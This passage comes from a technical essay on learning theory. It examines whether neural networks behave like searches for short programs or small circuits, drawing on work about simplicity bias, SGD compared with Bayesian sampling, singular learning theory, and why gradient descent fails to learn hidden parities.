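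Another referee, who had been positive, asked for a statistical test of whether the predicted and observed distributions matched, and had to ask again in the next round. The published paper refers to quantitative measures of similarity in its supplement. A further referee, brought in to assess the disagreement, thought that theorists already understood why very wide networks generalise. In the limit of infinite width, a network becomes a kernel method, which predicts by comparing each new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. Mingard and colleagues replied that the known formulas for the errors of such methods show how well a network's preferences must match the target, but do not explain why they match real data so often. This satisfied the referee, who recommended publication.

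The size of the network seems to me the weakest of these objections. A more serious problem is that different kinds of simplicity are hard to distinguish with only seven input bits. Functions that are lopsided, that change slowly from one input to the next, or that have small circuits are often the same ones. With a hundred input bits they can be very different, as parity shows.

### Architecture sets the preference

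In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Damien Teney and colleagues examined which parts of a network produce the preference for simple functions. They gave random weights to many kinds of networks and measured the complexity of the resulting functions in several ways, including how rapidly the output oscillates as the input changes and how well a list of outputs compresses. With relu, the functions stayed simple even with large weights and many layers. With tanh or sine instead, they became more complex as the weights grew. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, also helped keep functions simple. Transformers have the preference because they contain these components. Teney and colleagues concluded that the preference is not inherent to neural networks, and that one can design networks that favour almost any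 level of complexity.

Their next paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), tested whether the usual preference for simple functions is always best. They let an outer training process adjust the shape of the activation function, the non-linear function inside each neuron, to suit each task. For images, it found activation functions almost identical to ReLU and its smooth variants. For tables of data, some regression problems and small algorithmic tasks such as modular arithmetic, it found ones that made the network favour more complicated functions and predict better.

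The algorithmic tasks matter most for the program-search claim. Modular addition has a short program and a small circuit, so a preference for small circuits should help a network learn it. If a network learns it better after someone weakens its preference for simplicity, then relu favours a different kind of simplicity, closer to smoothness, where similar inputs get similar outputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) found similar evidence in transformers. With random weights, transformers favour functions of low sensitivity, meaning that flipping a single input bit rarely changes the output. In a parity, by contrast, flipping any relevant bit always changes the output.

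A weaker claim might hold despite these differences between architectures. Mingard argues in a thesis that a prior has to follow Zipf's law for a network to learn efficiently. If the probabilities fall off more slowly, some error remains, and if they fall off faster, many targets become too hard to learn. The law specifies how quickly probability must decline from the most common function to the rarest, but any functions could be the most common. The prior from the discussion of Sterkenburg, which favours random-looking functions, has the same curve as the original, so a Zipf curve is no evidence that the favoured functions have short programs.

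### Does SGD find what random guessing would find?

Instead of training a network, one can draw random weights until the network fits every example in the training set S. If a function f fits S, this method returns f with probability P(f)/P(S) by Bayes' rule, where P(f) is the probability that a random network computes f and P(S) is the probability that it fits S. If SGD returned each function with the same probability as this method, it would add no preference of its own to the prior and would only find a fitting function faster.

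Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021). In a typical experiment, they trained networks from many random starting points on 10,000 images in two classes, and identified each trained function by its labels on 100 test images, which allows 2^100 possible functions. Sampling random weights until some fit all 10,000 images is infeasible, so they estimated the Bayesian probabilities with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes random networks of infinite width. The functions SGD found most often were mostly those with the highest Bayesian probability, and SGD's probabilities roughly matched the Bayesian ones over many orders of magnitude. Changing the optimiser or the batch size made smaller differences.

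Louis (2024) cites a related finding that an error bound proven only for Bayesian sampling also gave fairly tight predictions for networks trained in the ordinary way on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. The conjectured reason is that the prior is so strongly biased that modest departures from Bayesian sampling don't matter much.

Chiang and colleagues carried out this guessing, which they called guess and check, in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). Because the number of guesses needed grows very quickly with the number of examples, they could only use small networks and at most a few dozen images. The guessed networks did about as well on new images as SGD-trained networks that fitted the training data equally well. Two other searches without gradients, which make random changes to the weights and keep those that lower the loss, gave similar results. These results show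 that networks can generalise without gradient descent, though SGD may still help them generalise on larger tasks, where guessing is impossible.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture?* (Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein, 2024) repeated the comparison while varying the shape of the network. Widening the networks made those trained by SGD better at predicting new images, but not those found by guess and check, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Making networks deeper hurt both to a similar degree, so that effect came from the architecture. The width result agrees with the finding of Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner that extra neurons help by giving SGD more ways out of a poor solution. It is also a problem for any account in which large networks generalise only because simple functions fill more of their weight space, since guess and check would then benefit from width too.

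### Finite and infinite networks

Many of the comparisons that favour the Bayesian account use wide networks or Gaussian processes, where agreement with SGD is easiest to explain. In a sufficiently wide network with standard settings, training changes each hidden neuron very little. Narrower networks, or wide ones with different settings, can learn features, meaning that their hidden neurons come to represent new intermediate quantities. According to Mingard, SGD approximates Bayesian sampling for wide networks, but the approximation breaks down when feature learning begins (thesis section "Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Depends on the neural network").

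Parity shows how much width can matter, even for an ideal Bayesian learner. In the infinite-width limit, the average Bayesian prediction from m examples is a weighted sum of m functions, one for each training input, which don't depend on the labels. The roughly 17 trillion parities of ten bits among 100 are uncorrelated with one another, so such a sum can capture at most a fraction m/(17 trillion) of a typical one. The infinitely wide network would therefore need trillions of examples. For the network with 1,000 hidden neurons and whole-number weights, the parity's share of the weight settings is at least 2^(−8,044). By the regret bound, a learner that averaged over all the network's weight settings would lose at most 8,044 bits, and so make at most 8,044 mistakes.

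Hänni has a similar worry about infinite width in general. He suspects, from calculations he calls only loosely worked out, that infinitely wide networks behave more like polynomial fits than like learners that prefer small circuits. A circuit works by computing intermediate values and reusing them, and a network whose hidden neurons hardly change during training can't learn new intermediate values. If he is right, agreement between SGD and a Gaussian process on a task is evidence that SGD is not searching for circuits on that task.

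### When the Bayesian network predicts worse

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Florian Wenzel and colleagues compared SGD with a more exact Bayesian method. They used a Monte Carlo method, which moves through weight space by small random steps so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its Bayesian probability. On photographs and film reviews, the averaged predictions of the networks it visited were worse than those of a single network trained by SGD. If SGD were merely an imperfect substitute for Bayesian sampling, the average should have done at least as well. The average improved considerably when they made the posterior "cold" by counting the evidence from the training data more than once, which concentrates the probability on the weights that fit best.

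A year later, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They used far more computation, running a more accurate Monte Carlo method on hundreds of specialised chips. Their Bayesian averages did better than SGD and didn't need a cold posterior. They traced most of the earlier effect to data augmentation (adding shifted or mirrored copies of the training images), which doesn't fit neatly into Bayes' rule. But their Bayesian networks did surprisingly badly, and worse than ordinarily trained ones, on corrupted images and other inputs unlike the training data.

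Neither result directly shows whether SGD and Bayesian sampling find the same functions, because both studies compare averages over many networks with networks trained one at a time, and averaging itself improves predictions. The 2020 result does rule out the assumption that Bayesian sampling is always the better method and SGD only an approximation that takes less compute. In the discussion published by Lucius and colleagues, Hänni said that he knew of no good reason to expect Bayesian networks to generalise well. He also doubted that practical samplers provide any evidence about true Bayesian learning, because he thought that in any feasible amount of time a sampler would probably move from its starting point to a nearby solution and stay there, which is much closer to what SGD does.

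### The map or the path?

Two advocates of mathematical theories of learning disagree about whether a function's share of weight space matters more than whether SGD can reach it. Zach Furman gives most of the credit to the parameter-function map, which determines those shares. Dmitry Vaintrob, who criticised Bushnaq's slides in the discussion with Hänni, gives it to what SGD can reach. They do not seem to have debated each other directly.

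Furman makes his case in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026). Deep learning works reasonably well with many optimisers, step sizes and other settings, so he doubts that any of these explains its success. What they share is the loss, which has two parts:

L(w) = ℓ(f_w)

The network determines the map from its weights w to the function f_w. The outer function ℓ measures the distance between the network's outputs and the correct ones. It is usually a simple bowl-shaped function, such as the average squared error. People use the same ℓ to fit polynomials, which don't perform nearly as well, so whatever makes neural networks perform better should lie in the map from w to f_w. Furman says this argument isn't conclusive, because it assumes that the details of the optimiser have only minor effects.

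Vaintrob argues in *The subset parity learning problem* that a solution is learnable only if it can be built from pieces that are each easy to find and each lower the loss. Parity can't be built this way, because the parity of only some of the right bits is uncorrelated with the full parity. He thinks SGD favours the most efficient solution among those that are a small change from what the network already does, which can be very different from the most efficient solution overall. He accepts that the distinction hardly matters within a small region of weight space or for simple parts of a network. He also says it isn't obvious that language models have to solve problems like parity.

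Vaintrob is right if "the map" means only the share of weight space that each function fills. If we cut weight space into tiny cubes of equal probability and shuffled them, every function would keep its share, so every Bayesian prediction would stay the same. But SGD would almost certainly fail, because a small step into the next cube would lead to an unrelated function, so the shares alone can't determine what SGD finds.

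Furman means more than shares, however. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

∇L(w) = J(w)ᵀ ∇ℓ(f_w)

where J(w) lists how fast each output changes with each weight. J belongs to the map, and shuffling the cubes would destroy the way it varies from place to place. Furman writes that learnability depends on which paths between functions the map provides, and he suggests that simple programs may lie on the way to more complicated ones. On this reading, Vaintrob's paths are a property of the map. The two positions are then compatible, though Furman's claim also becomes less informative, because a map that includes all its slopes and paths leaves little for anything else to explain.

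In the comments on *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman accepted that there is a substantial gap between Bayesian learning and SGD. One example he gave was pseudorandom functions, which look random to every efficient test. A large enough network can compute such a function with the right weights, so a Bayesian learner with unlimited time would find it. SGD, limited to a feasible number of steps, couldn't find it without breaking the cryptography behind it. He also noted that what SGD learns early affects what it can learn later, whereas a Bayesian learner reaches the same result whatever the order of the data. Still, he thought there was a good chance the Bayesian account is "like 80% of the story".

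That figure is a guess and would be hard to check. A decisive comparison would need a finite network that learns features, a task with a small circuit, and a sampler that draws functions in proportion to their shares. Guess and check samples this way, but it only works for a few dozen examples. Samplers that take small steps can handle more data, but Vaintrob argues that on parity they fail for the same reason as SGD.

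## Would averaging over all weights amount to a bounded form of Solomonoff induction?

Bushnaq first sketched a proof intended to show that a learner averaging over all of a network's weights carries out Solomonoff induction with limits on time and memory. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) replaced the sketch with a finished derivation that proves less. It gives an error bound for averaging over programs and one of the same form for averaging over weights. The equivalence of the two methods is still unproven and rests on a pair of conjectures.

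### Programs with limited length, time and memory

The learner predicts a label of 0 or 1 for each of a series of inputs and sees the correct label after each prediction. Its candidates are all programs of T bits, and each starts with the same weight, 2^(−T). A program reads the input and outputs a probability that the label is 1. The machine has s cells of working memory and stops every program after t steps. These limits make the method computable, although nobody could run 2^T programs in practice.

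The learner averages the programs' predictions and gives more weight to those that have predicted well so far. Its loss on each label is log₂(1/probability it gave to the correct label). Let μ* be any program within the limits, and let C(μ*) be the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Then, after any number of labels,

total loss of the average ≤ C(μ*) + total loss of μ*

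This is the regret bound from the discussion of Sterkenburg. The initial weight is at least 2^(−C(μ*)) because, by the padding argument, at least that share of the programs make exactly the same predictions as μ*.

A program that computes the parity of 10 hidden bits among 100 needs 44 bits to specify the subset and perhaps 200 more for everything else. The learner then loses at most 244 bits in total, however long the series is. Whenever it predicts wrongly, it has given the correct label a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least one bit. It therefore makes at most 244 mistakes.

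Because time and memory are limited, the learner can only match predictors that run within those limits, whereas without them it could match any source with a program of at most T bits. If all the predictors within the limits do badly, as they do on the output of a cryptographic generator, the bound is no use. Bushnaq observes that people predict a lot of real data well with a feasible amount of computation. He doesn't know why, but suggests it may have to do with how well the world lends itself to abstraction.

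The choice of machine matters a little more than in the unbounded theory. As in that theory, simulating one machine on another adds a fixed number of bits to every program. Simulation also multiplies memory use by a constant and raises the running time from t to the order of t log t, so the simulating machine needs somewhat higher memory and time limits to do as well as the one it simulates.

### The same bound for a network

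For a network, Bushnaq replaces the programs with weight settings, drawn evenly from a large cube. A single setting has no volume, so he counts all the settings that imitate it closely. A setting w imitates w* to within ε if, for every possible input and both labels, the logarithms of the probabilities that the two networks give differ by at most ε. The counterpart of description length is then

C(w*, ε) = log₂(1 / share of the cube that imitates w* to within ε)

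and for N labels the bound becomes

total loss of the average ≤ C(w*, ε) + Nε + total loss of w*

The proof is the same, with integrals in place of sums. The extra term Nε covers the imitators' small deviations from w*.

For example, suppose a network has 1,000 weights, each between −4 and 4, and some setting w* always gives the correct label a probability of 99%. Suppose also that matching w* to within ε = 0.001 requires 60 of the weights to each lie in a particular interval of width 1/128, and that the other 940 have no effect. Each interval covers 1/1,024 of its weight's range and so adds 10 bits to C(w*, ε), which comes to 600 bits. For 100,000 labels, Nε is 100 bits. The setting w* has a loss of 0.0145 bits per label, or 1,450 bits in total. The average over all weights therefore has a total loss of at most 600 + 100 + 1,450 = 2,150 bits, and gets at most 2.15% of the labels wrong.

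The bound holds for every ε, so we can choose the ε that makes it tightest. If the intervals shrink in proportion to ε, halving ε here would lower the bound by 50 bits because the imitators deviate less, but raise it by 60 bits because the intervals are narrower. With more labels, a smaller ε gives a tighter bound.

### Inputs from a changed source

The counting bound requires that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, and so do the main theorems of singular learning theory, the usual theory of Bayesian learning in networks. Bushnaq's bound doesn't, because its proof assumes nothing about how the inputs were chosen, and an imitator of w* must match it on every possible input, including kinds that haven't appeared yet. Suppose the task is to name the animal in a photograph, and the first 50,000 photographs were taken outdoors and the rest indoors. The 2,150-bit bound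 holds for the whole series as long as w* does well on both kinds.

The guarantee is limited because it assumes that the learner keeps receiving correct labels after the change. Two networks can agree on every outdoor photograph and disagree on every indoor one, so outdoor labels provide no evidence for choosing between them. The average may therefore predict badly indoors at first, and the bound only limits how much it can lose before the new labels correct it. In the example, most of the 600 bits could come after the switch. If someone trains a network on outdoor photographs and then uses it indoors without further labels, the bound doesn't guarantee that its first indoor answers will be right.

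Still, the bound shows what generalising to a new source would require. If one can rule out some inputs, such as photographs above a certain brightness, imitators no longer have to match w* on those inputs, so more settings qualify and C(w*, ε) may fall.

### The learning coefficient and program length

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses a similar volume. Let V(ε) be the share of weight settings whose average error on the training source is below ε, where the error measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. After a large number n of examples, a Bayesian learner's expected error is about λ/n, so λ has much the same role as the logarithm of the number of circuits in the counting bound.

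In a model where each of d weights affects the output in its own way, λ is d/2. Networks usually have smaller coefficients. For example, if a network with two weights, a and b, outputs a × b × x and the correct output is x, every pair with ab = 1 is perfect. The solutions therefore form a curve, and λ is ½ instead of 1. All networks with relu neurons have this freedom, since doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the output. The mathematician Daniel Murfet calls this a "boring technical thing" in the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). He thinks the theory is interesting because different solutions have different kinds of freedom, which reflect different ways of modelling the data.

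Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, connected λ to program length by studying Turing machines. A Turing machine's table has one row for each combination of state and symbol, and the row specifies what to write, which state to enter and which way to move. They turned every entry into a probability distribution, and the universal machine draws a new sample from that distribution each time it reads the entry. The table then has continuous parameters, like a network, and ordinary machines are the points where every distribution puts probability 1 on a single value.

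With M states and N symbols, each row has M + N parameters. They proved that

λ ≤ ½ (M + N) × c

where c is the smallest value of (states used) × (symbols used) among the machines that solve the problem. For example, with 10 states and 10 symbols there are 100 rows and 2,000 parameters. If a machine solves the problem with two states and three symbols, it consults at most six rows, and the other 94 can contain anything. So λ is at most 60, although half the number of parameters is 1,000.

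They also used sampling to estimate λ for a simple task, detecting whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. The table has 30 parameters. One solution leaves 14 of them free, so λ is at most 8. Their rough estimates ranged from 3.2 to 8.1, depending on string length and the sampler's temperature.

The coefficient λ also determines when a Bayesian learner moves from a simple, inaccurate program to a longer, better one. To a first approximation, the learner gives the most weight to the program with the smallest n × (loss per example) + λ ln n, where n is the number of examples. If one program has λ = 5 and another has λ = 20 but a loss per example that is 0.01 lower, the learner gives more weight to the first until it has seen about 14,000 examples.

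The theorem gives only an upper bound on λ, so a problem without a short program could still have a small λ. Murfet and Troiani (2025) show in *Programs as Singularities* that two machines with identical outputs can have different geometry around them, which lets a Bayesian learner distinguish between them. The geometry depends on how errors in reading the code affect the output. If a machine corrects such errors as it runs, small error probabilities barely raise the loss, and this gives an upper bound on λ. A longer program with redundancy could therefore fill more of the parameter space than a shorter, more fragile one.

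### Does the coefficient explain generalisation?

Joar Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. The discussion that followed reduced the objection to two points. The theorems describe the limit of infinite data, in which many methods do well, and they mostly abstract away from the parameter-function map, which determines which functions a network is biased towards.

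The fixed random function r from the discussion of Sterkenburg illustrates the second point. If we flip a network's output wherever r is 1, and flip the labels to match, every weight setting keeps its loss, so every learning coefficient λ stays the same. Watanabe's theorems therefore apply equally to the original network and to the altered one, which favours random-looking functions. The theorems give the error once λ is known, but they don't explain why λ should be small for photographs and text.

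Defenders of the theory replied by separating two puzzles. The first is how a model with far more weights than examples can avoid overfitting. Classical statistics penalises a model with d weights and n examples by (d/2) ln n, which would rule out large networks, but the theory replaces d/2 with a λ that can be much smaller. The second is why neural networks in particular do well on the data people care about. The defenders conceded that the theory doesn't yet explain much about this, and that popular accounts could easily lead readers to think otherwise. They thought experiments should determine whether the infinite-data limit is useful.

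The reply is fair, but it means this theory doesn't support the program-search claim, because that claim is about the second puzzle. Bushnaq's bound has the same gap. It holds for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including the altered network, and it is useful only if good predictors occupy a reasonable share of the weight space. Filling the gap would require showing that functions with short programs occupy such a share.

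### Translating between networks and machines

Bushnaq's two conjectures would do this. The first is that averaging over bounded programs does about as well as averaging over a network's weights:

loss of the program average ≤ C(w*, ε) + C(network) + rounding terms + loss of w*

Here C(network) is the length of a program that simulates the architecture. The second conjecture is the reverse:

loss of the network average ≤ C(μ*) + C(machine) + Nε + loss of μ*

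where C(machine) is the cost, in bits of weight space, of making the network behave as the bounded universal machine. If both were true, replacing programs with network weights would hardly matter more than changing the programming language.

Bushnaq expects something like the first to hold, and a simple construction supports this. A program can begin with a simulator for the network and treat the rest of its bits as the weights. Random bits then amount to random weights, so the only overhead, apart from rounding, is the simulator's length. The machine only needs enough time and memory to run the network, and must allow programs long enough to hold the weights.

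He thinks the second is false in general. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials of a fixed degree, which can't simulate a computer. Recurrent networks and transformers that write out a chain of thought can simulate one, and at first he thought this would be enough. When he tried to prove the conjecture for such transformers, the unused weights were an obstacle.

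A Turing machine never reads the rows it doesn't need, and a program can stop before it reaches its padding. In a transformer, though, every layer uses all its weights at every step and adds its results to the list of numbers that carries the computation. The surplus weights must not disturb that list, whatever their values. Protecting the computation requires fixing more weights, which takes more bits. In Bushnaq's attempts, these extra bits appeared as a factor greater than one multiplying C(μ*).

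A constant factor would be tolerable. A factor of 2 would raise the bound for the 244-bit parity program to 488 bits, which is still good, although the program's guaranteed share of the weight space would fall from 2^(−244) to 2^(−488). It would be far worse if the number of extra bits grew with the size of the network. If each of the 940 surplus weights in the earlier example had to stay within half of its range, the bound would rise by 940 bits. A million surplus weights would add a million bits, ten times what a learner loses by guessing 100,000 labels at random.

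Some papers describe transformers as approximations of Solomonoff induction but prove something different. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya et al., 2024) trains networks on the output of random programs and shows that an ideal learner of such data would predict as Solomonoff's method does. The preference for short programs comes from the training data, regardless of any bias in the weights. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) interprets lowering the training loss as shortening a program that prints the data. Any compression method gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest such program in this way, so the argument doesn't show that a transformer comes close to that minimum.

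### Circuits instead of programs

In the discussion published by Lucius and colleagues, Hänni suggested that circuits are a better comparison than programs, because networks already resemble circuits, whereas a short program may run for so long that no small circuit can replace it. He also thought, less confidently, that a prior over circuits might be more correct philosophically. In *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff*, he guessed that most combinations of architecture and prior would generalise poorly, so a correct theory would have to identify what else good generalisation requires.

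One such condition is the scale of the network's output. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, study fully connected networks with a fixed number of layers and N neurons in each hidden layer. The output is the average of the last layer's contributions, that is, their sum divided by N. This is called the mean-field scaling. The inputs are strings of d bits, all equally likely. They measure a function's complexity by its reduced entropy, the cost per neuron of finding it by chance:

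s = −(1/N) ln(probability that random weights have an average squared error of at most ε)

in the limit of large N. Every function has a finite s, but for some functions it may grow exponentially with d.

Their theorem states that three conditions are equivalent, where "polynomial" means polynomial in d:

- the reduced entropy is polynomial
- a network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the function to a small error
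- a Bayesian learner with this scaling reaches a small error from polynomially many examples, whether its width is polynomial or infinite

A function with a small circuit of suitable depth therefore needs relatively few examples, however many surplus neurons the network has.

The first half of the proof overcomes the problem of unused weights by using every neuron. Suppose a network with 1,000 neurons per layer computes the function. A network with a million neurons per layer can hold a thousand approximate copies of each original neuron. Each copy needs only the right average weight towards each group of copies. Within that constraint, the individual weights can take almost any value, because their variation matters only through the tiny differences between copies of the same neuron. How tightly each neuron's weights are constrained depends on the small network and stays the same as the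 large one grows.

The second half of the argument goes from a wide network to a small one. Vaintrob and Hänni pick polynomially many neurons at random from a very wide network that fits the function. They keep the neurons' values in the few directions that the data has shaped and draw new values from the prior in the other directions. They prove that the resulting small network agrees closely with the wide one on every input at once. The wide learner's functions are therefore close to those of a limited class of small networks, and a refined version of the counting argument shows that a learner that fits the examples also does well on new ones.

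This step is necessary because Bushnaq's bound alone would fail here. The total prior penalty on a function is about N × s, which grows without limit as the network widens. The learner in the theorem is also not quite an ordinary Bayesian one, because it multiplies the weight of the evidence by the width so that the evidence grows as fast as the penalty. This makes it a "cold" learner in the sense of Wenzel and colleagues, and it gets colder as the network widens.

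### Parity of 1,000 bits

In the discussion of the slides from Hänni's talk on this work, *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, a reader asked whether a network with tens of layers, each thousands of neurons wide, could learn the parity (exclusive-or) of 1,000 input bits. Computing this parity takes about 2,000 gates at depth 10. For Bayesian learning the answer was yes, and Hänni had a construction with a depth of only two. The learner doesn't know in advance that all 1,000 bits matter, so it has to single out this parity from 2^1000 possible ones, one for each subset of the bits.

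The infinitely wide kernel learner, which needs trillions of examples even for ten bits among 100, differs from this one by dividing the sum of the neurons' contributions by √N instead of N. With a million neurons of random sign, the sum is typically about 1,000. Dividing by √N gives an output of about 1, as large as the labels, so the network can fit the data if each neuron shifts by around a thousandth. The neurons stay practically random, and the learner can only combine the features it started with. Dividing by N gives an output of about 0.001. To reach 1, typical neurons have to change by about their own size, so the data can turn them into the intermediate values that a circuit needs.

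The result is the best support so far for the middle version of the program-search claim, at least for circuits, but it is much coarser than Solomonoff's preference for short programs. Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim that the constants in the polynomial bounds are practical, and the theorem doesn't specify how many examples the 1,000-bit parity needs. Translating between the conditions can also raise a size to a power that grows with the number of layers, and it doesn't preserve depth. The theorem can therefore separate functions with polynomial circuits from functions that need exponential ones, but it can't show that a 1,000-gate function has an advantage over a million-gate one. For these reasons, Vaintrob and Hänni present the link to circuits as motivation, not as a theorem.

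Its assumptions also leave out much of current practice. The activation function must be bounded, which excludes ReLU. Unlike Bushnaq's bound, the theorem covers only new inputs from the same uniform source. It describes a learner that averages over all settings of the weights, with no claim that any feasible training method behaves like it. The short answer to the reader's question about the 1,000-bit exclusive-or was "yes for bayesian learning, no for gradient descent".

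## Which small circuits are out of reach of gradient descent?

The parity of a hidden subset has a tiny circuit, and a learner that averaged over all possible settings of a network's weights would need only polynomially many examples to learn it. Gradient descent fails because the gradient hardly depends on which subset is hidden. The proof takes a few lines. According to the forum post *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted*, most people in machine learning don't know this result, and those who do often assume that its proof is complicated.

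### Why the gradient carries almost no information

Write the label χ_S(x) as +1 if an even number of the bits in S are 1, and as −1 otherwise. All inputs x of n bits are equally likely, and E stands for the average over them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, considered a network f_w whose loss is the average squared error:

L_S(w) = ½ E[(f_w(x) − χ_S(x))²]

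Let g(x) be the list of rates at which the output on x changes with each weight. The gradient is then

∇L_S(w) = E[f_w(x) g(x)] − E[χ_S(x) g(x)]

The first term is the same for every subset, and following it only shrinks the network's outputs towards 0, halfway between the two labels. Only the second term depends on S. It measures how strongly the entries of g correlate with the right parity.

Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, like perpendicular directions in space. A fixed arrow can't point along many perpendicular directions at once. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of its components add up to the square of its length. In the same way, the squared correlations of one entry g_j with all 2^n parities add up to E[g_j²]. Adding up the entries and averaging over the subsets gives

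average over S of |E[χ_S(x) g(x)]|² = G² / 2^n

where G² is the average of |g(x)|². This holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights, so a wider or deeper network doesn't escape it.

For n = 50 there are about 10^15 subsets. The informative term typically has size G/2^25, the square root of its average square, which is about one part in 34 million of G. Rounding error in a 32-bit floating-point number can be about twice as large, up to one part in 17 million. In practice, training also estimates the gradient from a batch of m random examples instead of averaging over all 2^50 inputs. This adds a sampling error of around G/√m, which shrinks to the size of the informative term only when m reaches about 10^15.

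The problem is much easier if the learner has to consider only subsets of three bits. There are 19,600 such subsets of 50 bits, so the informative term's typical size is at most G/140, and about 20,000 examples reduce the sampling error to that level. For ten relevant bits among 100, the corresponding figures are G/4,200,000 and 17 trillion examples.

Gaussian elimination solves the 50-bit problem from 60 examples about 99.9% of the time, in roughly 150,000 elementary steps. Averaging the examples loses the exact equations that elimination needs.

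Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on random parities, using one hidden layer with ten times as many neurons as input bits, which is more than enough to compute any such parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as they added bits, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that parity can be hard to learn even without bad local minima, where the weights get stuck because every small change makes the loss worse. Such minima are a common explanation for failed training. The paper studies tree tensor networks, in which each node multiplies together values from separate branches of a tree. These networks can compute every parity, so the barrier applies to them. Yet the paper proves that if the network can compute the target, every local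 minimum whose weights are as small as possible for the function they compute is a perfect solution. From any imperfect setting of the weights, there is also a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises.

The difficulty is that the path can be almost flat. Near a half-learned parity of n bits, moving a distance d lowers the loss by at most d^(n/2), ignoring constant factors. For 50 bits, a move of 0.1 lowers it by at most about 10^−25. This agrees with the calculation above, because when the loss hardly changes, its gradient carries hardly any information.

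### Statistical queries

In the 1990s Michael Kearns defined a class of learners that never see individual examples. Instead, the learner makes statistical queries. Each query is a function φ(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and the learner receives the average of φ over all inputs, with an error of at most τ, the tolerance. Kearns proved that no such learner can find hidden parities with a polynomial number of queries and a reasonable tolerance.

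This follows from the Pythagorean argument, because a query's squared correlations with the parities add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² of the 2^n parities can therefore shift the query's answer by more than τ (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). With a tolerance τ of 0.001, one query can test at most a million parities. Testing all of them would take about a billion queries for 50 bits and about 10^24 for 100 bits.

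Full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient from all the data, fits this description. Each entry of the gradient is an average over examples, and rounding or added noise sets the tolerance. Training a network with a trillion weights takes a trillion queries per step, so reaching 10^24 queries would take about a trillion steps. With far fewer steps, nearly every subset is compatible with the same sequence of gradients, so training ends at the same network for nearly all of them, and one network can't match many parities at once.

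Ordinary SGD computes gradients on small batches, which can reveal more than the average gradient over all the data. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a nearly constant average gradient therefore doesn't prove that SGD fails. The right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out how the answer depends on the batch size b and the rounding precision ρ of the gradient, whose entries lie between −1 and 1. They proved two results:

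- If bρ² is larger than a constant times the logarithm of (steps × weights), SGD can learn nothing that statistical queries can't.
- If bρ is below 1/8, SGD on a specially designed network can do as well as any method that learns from examples.

One example can change the average over a batch of b examples by about 1/b, and rounding finer than 1/b preserves that change. The construction uses this to recover a single example. It counts how many examples in a batch begin with a certain string of bits, and lengthens the string from batch to batch until only one example matches. It then reads the rest of that example from the gradient.

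For a batch of 1,000 examples, the second condition requires a precision of 1/8,000, or 13 bits. Standard 32-bit arithmetic is much finer, so the statistical-query limit doesn't by itself rule out parity learning by SGD as people usually run it. The proof for small batches has to use some property of ordinary networks and their starting weights.

The barrier averages over subsets, so it also leaves open whether some particular parity is easy. The parity of all n bits has no hidden subset to find, yet standard networks fail on it too. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved a result that covers this case for networks with one hidden layer of relu neurons and random Gaussian starting weights. Each neuron is active on some inputs and inactive on others. They showed that for a neuron with random weights, the average squared correlation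 between this on-off pattern and a parity of k bits is below 6e^(−k/4), which is less than 10^−10 for 100 bits. The gradient is therefore tiny almost everywhere, and training amounts to a random walk.

The theorem's conditions differ from those of ordinary training. It uses a simplified loss and adds random noise as large as the starting weights at every step. With 1,000 neurons, a million steps and noise of size 1, the threshold for guaranteed failure is more than 2,000 relevant bits, while the networks in the 2017 experiment were already failing at around 30.

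### Parities of a few bits

Networks can learn parity when only a few of the input bits matter. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on parities of two, three or four bits among 10, 20 or 30. In their main experiments, every combination of network type, batch size and distribution of initial weights had some step size at which at least 5 of 25 runs succeeded within 100,000 steps. With k relevant bits among n, the number of steps grew roughly as n^(ck) for a small constant c, though the growth became steeper for larger n.

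The error typically stayed at the level of guessing for most of the run and then dropped suddenly. Several findings suggest that training was not searching blindly for the right subset, even though blind search could produce the same pattern. Blind search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any later one, yet none of a million runs finished much earlier than usual. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights, and runs that shared them took similar times even when they saw different examples.

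Barak and colleagues trace the success to a small difference in the gradient. The on-off pattern of a neuron with random weights correlates slightly with parities, and more with parities of few bits than of many. If input bit i belongs to S, the gradient for the weight from i to that neuron depends on the neuron's correlation with the parity of the other k − 1 relevant bits. Otherwise, it depends on the weaker correlation with a parity of k + 1 bits.

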